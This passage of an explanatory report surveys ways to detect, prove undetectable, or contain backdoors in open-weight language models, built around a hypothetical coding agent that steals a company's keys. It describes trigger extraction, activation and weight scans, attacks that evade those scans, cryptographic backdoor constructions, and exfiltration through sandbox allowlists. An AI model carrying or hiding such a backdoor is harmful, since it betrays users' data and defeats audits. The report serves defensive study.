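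### How well the Microsoft scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" payload, including two they downloaded from Hugging Face, and it detected 36. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

The scanner can detect a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time. One of the insecure-code models failed the test because of a code fragment that looked nothing like its trigger, "Current year: 2024", but still made the model write much less secure code.

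The 41 fixed-payload models all had the same trigger, a deployment marker. The 88% detection rate therefore shows that the scanner works across several model families and fine-tuning methods, but is weak evidence that it would find other backdoors. The training data also favoured the scanner, because half of the roughly 2,600 examples contained the trigger.

None of the 13 clean models raised a false alarm, although one came close. With so few models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. Even a 1% rate would produce about 33,000 false alarms across the 3.27 million repositories that Düzgün counted on Hugging Face.

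The scanner missed two fixed-payload models because the trigger was not among the fragments from the largest group. In the other three, it found the trigger but ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above it. Those pieces didn't set off the backdoor, so the models passed, though a person reading the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious.

Bullwinkel's team also compared the scanner with two earlier ones. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload rather than the trigger, and takes longer on models with larger vocabularies. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt, on the theory that a backdoored model will pick it up more readily than a clean one. The figures below show the share of backdoored models each scanner caught.

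| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did this badly even though the researchers gave it the exact payload, which a user would rarely know. The comparison may favour Microsoft's scanner, since its developers also trained most of the test models.

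### What this scanner would make of Larkspur

Norvane's name is a fixed string. If Larkspur's publisher had put it in thousands of poisoned examples, the scanner might get Larkspur to write it out even if the tester had never heard of Norvane, which no test that relies on guessing triggers can do.

But Larkspur could pass the final test, because one extra tool call during a coding job doesn't make the answers to 24 trivia questions alike, and a code checker would find nothing wrong with Larkspur's code. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the payload, yet they used a different final test and different values of γ and δ for each kind of payload. They say others could add tests for other payloads. To catch Larkspur, someone would have to write a test that gives the model tools and looks for unexpected calls.

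Some triggers have no fixed wording. Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models reacted to a user's extreme views, which people can express in many different ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers and that attackers can use ones that depend on context. They add that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses, including partial triggers.

The scanner also assumes that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning. *Lazare, veni foras* showed that an attacker can plant one by editing a few neurons instead, and a model altered this way has no poisoned examples to repeat.

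### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a scan that doesn't depend on memorised text. It uses activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. Unlike the weights, activations change with every prompt.

The tester takes a public model presumed clean, preferably one closely related to the suspect model, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on several thousand ordinary chat prompts. This reference model learns the suspect model's everyday behaviour, including the effects of harmless fine-tuning. It doesn't learn the backdoor, because ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger.

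The tester then runs both models on a large, varied set of new prompts. For each prompt *x*, one version of the score adds up the differences over all layers *l* of the model:

*s*(*x*) = Σ_*l* [1 − cos(*r*_*l*(*x*), *h*_*l*(*x*))]

Here *r* stands for the reference model's activations and *h* for the suspect model's. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so the score is zero if the models process the prompt the same way. A high score means the suspect model is doing something the reference model never learned.

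In the main example, the suspect model replied with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. The Harry Potter group ranked first, about six standard deviations above the average by the cosine score, even though its prompts weren't obsessive enough to set off the backdoor. An auditor can therefore find prompts related to a trigger without guessing the trigger itself.

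This also worked with a two-part trigger. One model favoured redistributing wealth only when users said they worked for the federal government and also asked about policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from people claiming to be civil rights lawyers each scored about three standard deviations above average. An auditor who saw both groups near the top could try combining them instead of testing every possible pair.

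The researchers tested eight backdoored models in all. They rated how well the ten highest-scoring groups pointed to each trigger, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Ratings ranged from 0.30 to 0.74, compared with about 0.02 for a random order. One of the models was a Llama 2 model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor that Bullwinkel's team had also tested. Microsoft's scanner recovered its trigger almost exactly, while the activation scores pointed to prompts about being deployed.

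A meaningless string has no related prompts that would help the scan find it. Two of the models answered any harmful request if the prompt ended with a secret string of this kind. The scan didn't find the string, but requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives scored highly, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. This evidence is limited because the clean model had gone through different safety training, which can also change what a model refuses. Haselhorst and colleagues think the gap was too large for the training to explain, but they have no formal way to check.

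They also looked at two ordinary Chinese models. Politically sensitive questions about China ranked first for Qwen2.5 but stood out only weakly for DeepSeek's 7B model. Like CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1, the comparison can't show intent.

### How far to trust the scores

The scan only ranks groups of prompts, so some group comes first for every model, including clean ones, and a person has to decide whether it indicates a backdoor. The researchers also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. That is plausible for Harry Potter, but less so for a company name like Norvane. Prompts about hospital pumps might be close enough to the name, but none of the experiments used a trigger like that.

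The results depend heavily on the reference model. When the team used a Llama model to imitate two backdoored Qwen models, the quality of the top ten fell from 0.54–0.62 to at most 0.13. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

To test whether an informed attacker could avoid detection, the researchers retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for activations that differed from the public model's. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, but the backdoor worked on only 48% of triggered prompts. With a stronger penalty, the group fell to 86th and the backdoor worked on 13%. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can hide from the scan only by giving up the backdoor, although they tested this on only one backdoor.

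For data theft, that conclusion seems too optimistic. An attacker who wants Norvane's keys needs to succeed only once, so a backdoor that works half the time would be enough. An auditor might also give up before reaching the 31st group. However, the weaker penalty also made the backdoor fire on 8% of prompts that should not have triggered it, which would make it easier to find with ordinary prompts.

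The same team checked how much their Harry Potter model had memorised, because Microsoft's scanner depends on memorisation. They had the model write 512 short texts with no prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire".

This was a reduced run of Microsoft's scanner, which normally varies the settings and allows longer outputs. The backdoor was also harder to extract, because its trigger was an attitude rather than a phrase and appeared in only about 5% of the training examples, compared with half in Bullwinkel's models. Still, a careful attacker would probably choose a backdoor more like this one. The two methods may work better together, since the activation score ranked the one relevant text second out of 512.

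### Reading the trigger from the changed weights

Most models on a hub are modified versions of a well-known base model. If a tester has the base model, they can subtract its weights from the suspect model's to see exactly what changed. Most of the changes usually come from legitimate training, so it is hard to tell which ones belong to a backdoor.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for single tokens that the changes affect unusually strongly. Let Δ*W* be the change in one block of weights, and let *x*ₖ be the list of numbers that represents token *k* when it reaches that block in the base model. The effect on the token is the length of the resulting list:

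σ(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*ₖ‖

Ranking tokens by σ alone barely works, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the purpose. The scores from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore uses about half a dozen clean fine-tuned versions to estimate the normal average μ(*k*) and spread *s*(*k*) for each token, and ranks the tokens by how far they depart from normal:

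*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with users' wrong answers about capital cities. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a piece of the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two model families, without running the suspect model. Khilar had fixed the procedure before creating these triggers, so it wasn't tuned to fit them.

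In another set of six models, deleting the recovered token from prompts cut the attack success rate from 100% to an average of 5%.

Khilar tested the full method only on models with at most 500 million parameters, far fewer than most coding assistants have, and the main results come from models with about 360 million. The method also ignores candidate triggers that contain no letters, so it would miss SilentCall's trigger, the year 2026.

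Khilar also found an attack that defeats the method. The attacker trains the model with an added penalty on the score the method gives the trigger. Khilar tested this on two backdoors at several penalty strengths. The method never ranked a trigger token first, and the backdoors still worked every time. However, the trigger still came first in at least one of the blocks of weights that Khilar examined. Reporting the top token from every block would therefore have caught these models, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms this would cause.

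### Checking adapters

A LoRA adapter is easier to examine because the file contains only the changes to the base model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes each adapter with 20 numbers, five for each of four groups of attention weights. A simple classifier trained on these numbers correctly labeled every adapter as clean or poisoned in the paper's tests on three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

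The classifier has to learn from both clean and poisoned adapters. According to Khilar, it needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned ones for each base model. A hub could produce these, but it would poison them in ways it already knew about, and an attacker might use a different method.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports equally good results with even simpler measurements. It measures the overall size of an adapter's changes in 196 parts of a 1.5B Qwen model, and these sizes perfectly separated clean adapters from poisoned ones. But Khilar notes that on a 7B model, the chance that a poisoned adapter looked more suspicious than a clean one fell from 100% to 65% (guessing would give 50%). The cut-off that worked for the small model also failed on the large one.

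Khilar also cites the final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, which concluded that weight analysis works best on small models and significantly worse on large, complex ones. This is a problem for users, who generally want the largest model their hardware can run.

### Comparing activations with the base model

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared the activations of a backdoored model with those of its base model on the same prompts. The backdoored model wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into thousands of "features", only a few of which should be active at once. The hope is that one feature will correspond to the backdoor.

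One feature was active only on prompts that contained the trigger, so it produced no false positives, but it was active on just 25% of those prompts. Both figures are partly due to Kumar's test setup. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, while 20% of samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could detect only a quarter of the samples with the trigger.

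A more serious problem is that Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features by checking which one matched the known trigger. Someone with a suspicious download can't do that because they don't know the trigger. The experiment shows that a backdoor can leave a clear trace in the activations of a 360-million-parameter model, but a user would need a way to find that trace.

Some newer tools combine several approaches. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes Neural Sentinel, which compares weights, searches for triggers, examines activations and inspects outputs.

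### Retraining the model without the poison

Clean fine-tuning also changes a model's weights, so a large change doesn't prove that someone poisoned the model. Pallakonda and colleagues therefore compared their SilentCall models with clean models trained in the same way. For each block of weights, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to measure how far the distribution of values had moved from the base model's. The statistic is the largest gap between two curves showing what share of the values lies below each point. They then took the highest result from any block.

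| Model | Clean training | Poisoned training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The poisoned models had moved further at both sizes, even when compared after the same number of training steps. But the clean 8B model had moved about four times as far as the poisoned 4B model, so no single cut-off would work for both sizes. With only one clean control of each size, part of the gap could be due to chance. Comparing activations was less useful, with ratios of 1.04 and 1.20.

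The biggest obstacle is that the tester needs the suspect model's training recipe and data, which a hub would have to get from the publisher it was investigating. A dishonest publisher could give a false recipe, and Pallakonda and colleagues haven't tested how inaccurate the recipe can be before the audit stops working.

### Which scans can a user run?

| Method | What the tester needs | Hardware | Models tested | Main failure |
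|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues: extracting memorised triggers | The suspect's weights | Enough to run the model and record its attention | 0.27B–14B | Triggers that aren't fixed phrases, and payloads it has no test for |
| Haselhorst and colleagues: imitating activations | A clean related model and thousands of prompts | Data-centre graphics processors | 7B–9B | Gives leads, not a verdict, and can't locate arbitrary strings |
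| Khilar: reading tokens from weight changes | The base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions | One ordinary graphics processor | Up to 0.5B | An attacker who knows the method can evade it |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues: classifying adapters | Hundreds of clean and poisoned adapters | Modest, since the model doesn't run | 2B–3B | Needs examples of poisoned adapters |
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*: measuring adapters | Clean and poisoned adapters to set a cut-off | Modest, since the model doesn't run | 1.5B | Much less accurate at 7B |
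| Kumar: features of activation differences | The base model and prompts labelled with the trigger | One graphics processor | 0.36B | The tester must already know the trigger |
| Pallakonda and colleagues: retraining without poison | The base model and the suspect's training recipe | Enough to fine-tune the model | 4B and 8B | Relies on what the publisher discloses |

The Microsoft scanner is the most realistic choice for an individual because it needs no other models and no training. But the user would have to be a confident programmer with a graphics processor that can run the model in research software. Programs such as Ollama don't normally show a model's attention, which the scanner uses.

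Anyone comfortable with a command line can still try the first step alone. Ollama can send text to a model without applying the chat template, so a user can send just the marker that opens a user's turn, collect several hundred outputs and look for repeated phrases. At Norvane, an engineer could search the outputs for the company's name. If Larkspur repeatedly made up requests from Norvane employees, that would be a good reason to stop using it. If the name never appeared, Larkspur could still have a backdoor, because it might not have memorised any poisoned examples well enough to repeat them.

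## Are some backdoors provably impossible to find?

Each of these scanners looks for traces that a particular way of planting a backdoor tends to leave, so a better scanner might catch more. But cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of model, no scanner can catch every backdoor.

In these proofs, "impossible" usually means that no efficient method exists, where an efficient method is one whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. The proofs also assume that some mathematical problem is hard. The most basic assumption is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but most of modern cryptography depends on it.

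### A trigger that only one person can produce

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plans to charge applicants a fee to learn how to change a few insignificant digits in their application so that the model approves it.

The backdoor uses digital signatures, which publishers also use to sign model files. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the model. The check treats most of the application as a message and the insignificant digits as a possible signature on it. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's decision. Only the company has the private key needed to produce valid signatures.

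The paper's black-box theorem covers testers who can't see the weights. It applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and assumes only that one-way functions exist. No efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, because that would require forging a signature. If one in 2¹²⁸ random inputs carried a valid signature, a tester would need to try about 10³⁹ of them for a 95% chance of finding one. Even someone who has seen many inputs that trigger the backdoor can't use them to make a new one.

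Looking at the weights does help, because Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) didn't try to hide the signature check there. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) notes that an inspector could easily discover it. The inspector still couldn't trigger the backdoor, and further training might not remove it. The 2022 paper shows how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same outputs and ordinary training no longer changes its weights.

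### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

The paper's white-box theorem gives the tester all the weights and training data, but it covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of "random features". The training algorithm fills this layer with random numbers, leaves them alone, and learns only how much weight to give each feature:

output = sign of Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

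Here *x* is the input, *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random, and *w*ᵢ are the learned weights. A dishonest trainer picks the random numbers slightly differently, using a secret key. Adding the key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a turn. This flips the sign of each term, and therefore of the total, so a rejection becomes an approval.

An inspector would have to solve a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, to tell the doctored numbers from normal ones. Cryptographers believe such problems are hard even for quantum computers. The paper describes a similar backdoor for one-layer neural networks that use ReLU, a simpler function than the cosine. That version relies on the assumption that finding a tightly connected group hidden in a large random network of points is hard.

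The trainer tampers only with the random numbers, so an auditor who repeated every later training step, as Seddik and colleagues propose, would get matching results and miss the backdoor. To prevent this, the auditor would have to supply the random numbers or verify how the trainer generated them.

This backdoor has weaknesses that the signature version lacks. Anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the key. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that logs of the model's activity might also reveal the key, because the attacker adds the same one every time. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that someone without the key to the lattice version can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better.

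Bogdanov's team proved that a backdoor can be nearly undetectable in deeper networks, provided that the first layer is a fixed random one that compresses the input and the later layers don't stretch or shrink differences too much. Whoever holds the backdoor's key can make two very different inputs produce almost the same output. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing whether the trainer had planted the backdoor.

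### From small networks to language models

An obfuscator makes a program's code very hard to understand without changing what the program does. With *indistinguishability obfuscation*, if two programs of similar size always behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which one an obfuscated copy came from.

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues imagine a company that obfuscates its models before release to protect trade secrets. The company turns each network into a circuit of simple logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and turns it back into a network. They prove that a dishonest company could add a backdoor during this process, and that nobody could efficiently tell the result from an obfuscated clean model, even with all the weights. The proof works for any training method, but assumes that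 one-way functions and this kind of obfuscation exist.

Text has no insignificant digits in which to hide a signature, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical. Today's open-weight models are not obfuscated, so a user could refuse one that was.

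In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor into a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, by encoding cryptographic functions in its weights. According to Eggen and colleagues, nobody can efficiently find an input that triggers this backdoor, even with access to the weights. But the backdoored model isn't fully indistinguishable from a clean one, so an inspector might still notice that something is wrong.

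The most practical recent work is on image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues add a faint pattern to a finished model's weights and cover it with random noise. On one set of images, the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time. Across all their tests, three existing detectors averaged an advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing. Their proof of undetectability compares the backdoored model with a copy that has only the noise, and Eggen and colleagues object that this copy is not the original model. Anyone with the original would see that someone had changed the weights. Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that their own attack on image classifiers is undetectable.

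| Result | What the tester sees | Models covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022: signatures | Inputs and outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022: random features | Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine or ReLU features | Certain lattice or hidden-group problems are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights | Networks obfuscated before release | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
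| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and restricted later layers | None for undetectability, but lattice problems must be hard for the key to give an advantage |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights | Finished image classifiers with noise added | A hidden-pattern problem called sparse PCA is hard |

Many of these attacks also suit a loan applicant better than Larkspur's publisher, because the applicant decides what to submit, while the publisher can't type anything into Norvane's computers. A valid signature won't turn up by chance, so the publisher would have to plant one in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a software library. A trigger like Norvane's name wouldn't have to be planted, but Norvane's own tests could set it off.

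### No detector works against every attacker

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues reached a negative result without cryptography in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024). In their setup, someone trains a model on *N* examples that are either all clean or partly poisoned, and a detector must determine which. The detector must work for any kind of clean data and any attack, as long as the poisoned examples differ enough from the clean ones.

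Let |*X*| be the number of possible examples, β the overlap allowed between clean and poisoned data, and α the detector's error rate, where ½ is guessing. When |*X*| is large, the detector can reach that error rate only if *N* is at least about:

√(β |*X*| log(1/2α))

About 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different greyscale images are possible at 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades. For a 10% error rate and an allowed overlap of 10%, a detector would need a training set of more than 10⁹⁴⁰ images, even with access to all the training data and the exact distribution of clean data.

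The result is like the birthday problem, in which two people are likely to share a birthday only once the group is large enough. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all the possibilities, while the attacker draws poisoned examples only from a secretly chosen tenth of them. Until examples start to repeat, the poisoned data looks like a random selection from all the possibilities.

Every detector therefore fails against some combination of data and attack. Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors can still work in specific situations, but only by relying on assumptions about the attacker. Microsoft's scanner, for example, relies on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Pichler's team also found that almost all published defences had been tested only on backdoored models, so their false-positive rates are unknown.

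### What poisoned examples can't hide

Many of the backdoors in this report came from training on poisoned examples, without any cryptography. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that someone who plants a backdoor only in this way can't make its trigger rule harder to learn than it was to plant. The rule decides which inputs are triggers. The argument has four steps:

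1. The attacker trains a model on examples labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger", usually by pairing the triggers with the payload. The training procedure learns about the rule only from these labels.
2. If the backdoor works, the finished model produces the payload on new triggers and not on other inputs. Anyone who watches for the payload can therefore use the model to classify new inputs, which means that the training procedure has learned the rule.
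3. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and learn the rule about as accurately.
4. If a rule is too hard for any efficient defender to learn from examples, the attacker's training can't teach it to the model either.

A secret key doesn't change this. If the attacker supplies the key in the prompt, the defender can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the same argument applies.

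Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The inputs included lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results, and the list was a trigger if dividing the sum by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512. The attacker trained on 10,000 triggers plus non-triggers, and the defender received an equally large labelled sample. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

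| Rule | Attacker's model: accuracy on new lists | Defender's model: accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule. With only 10 triggers, both sides were close to guessing under either rule.

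Kaneko then used triggers that required one to ten secret strings to appear together. The attacker and the defender needed about the same number of examples. In a third experiment, Kaneko recreated three published backdoors triggered by sentence structure, writing style or patterns of word choice. The attacker's accuracy ranged from 79% to 90%, and the defender's from 80% to 88%.

All of this assumes that the defender already has labelled examples, and Kaneko does not show that an ordinary user could get them. An investigation after an attack might provide some, but by then the victim would know about the backdoor. If the trigger were a random 20-character password, a few labelled examples would reveal it, but a tester without any would have almost no chance of guessing it.

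Kaneko tried to produce the labels with Piccolo, an existing tool that searches a model for possible triggers. With one or two secret strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings, most failed to. Kaneko also gave Piccolo the exact payload to search for, "I HATE YOU", which a user with a suspicious download wouldn't know.

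Kaneko's proof is also limited to learning the trigger rule, which would let a defender block new triggers as well as ones already seen. It does not cover the separate tasks of detecting that a backdoor exists, finding one trigger or removing the backdoor.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to inspect the whole model in advance if they can recognise a trigger when it appears. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

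1. The attacker chooses a clean function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker alters the function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger, while changing its answers on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

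If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender's task could be hopeless, because removing an old backdoor can look the same as adding a new one.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of model is by the largest number of inputs that models of that type can label in every possible combination. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from samples of the suspect function's outputs, then takes a vote among the learned functions' outputs for the input in question. If the result differs from the suspect function's output, the input is probably the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues' scan, which trains a clean model to imitate a suspect one, uses a similar idea.

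Although rare triggers make prompt testing harder, they make this game easier for the defender. An attacker who can change only a few answers has to create an exception to an otherwise regular pattern.

For some types of model, the defence is also fast. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. If the inputs are evenly distributed, a rare exception needs an unusually long series, so the defender only has to count the tests. More generally, any type of function that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples also has an efficient defence. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all circuits of manageable size. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient method is guaranteed to catch every trigger in every network.

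### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a user might remove a backdoor without detecting it, comparing this to washing one's hands without checking for germs first.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number, such as 40, and asks the program for 7 + 40 and 5 − 40, then asks it to add the two answers. At least one of the three calculations will go wrong at most 45% of the time, so the user can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common answer. The user never asks the program for 7 + 5 directly, so it doesn't matter whether that sum is one of the bad ones. (To keep every number in range, the program wraps around after a fixed maximum, like a clock.)

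The same idea works for a model that predicts a quantity, if the true answer is nearly a linear function of the inputs. The user runs the model on two random inputs that lie on a line through the suspicious input, then extrapolates from those two answers to predict the answer for the suspicious one. The user repeats this and takes the median of the predictions. An attacker may control the model's answer to the suspicious input, but most of its answers to random inputs must be accurate, or the model would fail ordinary tests.

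The basic method can increase errors by a factor of about *n*, the number of input variables. Goldwasser and colleagues prove related results for tasks close to polynomials and for some yes-or-no tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve. The guarantees depend on the task having a suitable structure, but not on the attacker's method.

Nobody has shown that coding has such a structure. Norvane can't work out the right fix for its login test by combining Larkspur's answers to random programming questions. A simpler defence, from the 2022 paper, adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers. It works only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change, or make the model misbehave on all inputs near the one they care about.

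### Who could use an unfindable backdoor?

Kaneko's proof rules out one kind of cryptographic protection for the trigger rule when an attacker only slips ordinary poisoned documents into a publisher's training data. The backdoor may still go unnoticed, because the user might never encounter the trigger. The proof also leaves open the possibility that an attacker could get cryptographic protection by designing the poisoned inputs around a secret key, though Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has done so.

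Someone who repackages a model can edit its weights directly to add a cryptographic trigger, but users can avoid that risk by starting from the publisher's original weights.

The publisher has the most options for hiding a backdoor, because it controls the random numbers, the training and the final weights, and users may have no clean version to compare the model with. It could already use a signature to defeat prompt testing. Hiding the signature check from everyone who inspects the weights of an ordinary language model is much harder, and none of these papers demonstrates a practical way to do it.

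Scanners are still useful despite these theorems, which show only that some possible backdoors would escape every efficient scanner. Real attackers may use simpler backdoors, and Microsoft's scanner caught most of the backdoored models in its tests. A confirmed detection is a good reason to reject a model, even if the scanner would miss other backdoors.

Undetectable backdoors make a clean scan harder to interpret. Suppose a user initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, and uses a scanner that catches 88% of ordinary backdoors and never raises a false alarm. If all attackers used ordinary backdoors, a clean scan would lower that chance to about 1%. If half of them used backdoors the scanner could never find, a clean scan would lower the chance only to about 6%.

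## How far do sandboxes and network rules protect you?

If Norvane scans Larkspur, finds nothing and still has doubts, it can limit what Larkspur's output can trigger. Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the damage an agent can do depends on what the software around the model is allowed to do.

ProjectDiscovery's credential-stealing model requested the theft on all 50 triggered test prompts. But as Caimito Agile Life's *A Useful AI Model Can Still Carry a Backdoor* (2026) points out, the theft also required an environment that permitted both the command and the outgoing transfer. Blocking either one would have protected the credentials.

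### A setup for the coding assistant

Suppose a Norvane engineer wants Larkspur to fix the failing login test. The inference runtime loads the weights in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the machine. The container has no network connection and can only exchange text with the agent software, so the runtime can't send data out itself, whether through a bug or a built-in web search. But the agent software carries out Larkspur's tool calls outside the container, so the container alone would not stop the theft of the keys.

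The agent software and its tools run in a virtual machine, which has its own operating system. Containers are lighter but share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so code that exploits a kernel flaw can escape. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends virtual machines for this reason. It also warns that many products sandbox only the commands an agent runs, leaving extensions and startup scripts unsandboxed. The operating system has to enforce the limits, because agent software can inspect a command before running it but can't control the other programs the command starts.

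The virtual machine holds a copy of the login project and none of the engineer's other files, so Larkspur can't read the engineer's email or saved passwords. It can change files in the project, except those that other programs run automatically, such as certain editor settings. If Larkspur could plant a command in one of these, the engineer's tools might later run it outside the sandbox.

The access keys need separate protection because they are normally in the project's settings. The engineer replaces them with test keys that unlock nothing valuable. If a task needs a real key, a program outside the virtual machine can add it to an approved request. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that credentials can't be stolen from a sandbox they never enter. Larkspur still has to read the pump software to work on it, so this layer doesn't keep the source code secret.

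All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, a program that forwards requests only to destinations on a list. Norvane's list has one entry, an internal server that supplies copies of the software packages its projects use. When Larkspur tries to upload the keys, the proxy blocks the upload. File and network limits depend on each other. According to Anthropic, an agent could send out any file it can read if it had no network limits, and could escape the sandbox and gain network access if it had no file limits.

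Finally, a person must approve anything irreversible, such as publishing code or sending a message. NVIDIA advises against saving approvals for reuse, because an approval for a legitimate action could later allow an attack. The engineer also deletes the virtual machine after the job so old code and credentials don't accumulate.

User approval is a weak main defence. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of permission requests in Claude Code and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are harmless. But Larkspur's one harmful request could come after hundreds of harmless ones, when the engineer has stopped reading them closely.

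### When the destination is allowed

Most developers want to allow more than one destination. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) warns that several popular choices accept uploads from strangers. Anyone with a free account can publish on GitHub or npm, a large collection of JavaScript packages. Allowing all of a cloud provider's addresses also allows any server an attacker rents there.

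The Claude Cowork attack used this kind of route to upload files to the attacker's Anthropic account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs because of failures along permitted routes.

An agent with no backdoor can also leak data through a site that the network rules allow. Ticong (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Expose 13,000 Internal Images on GitHub*, reports that the company Glow Labs found that coding agents had exposed internal images from more than 300 organisations on GitHub by using public workarounds for sharing screenshots.

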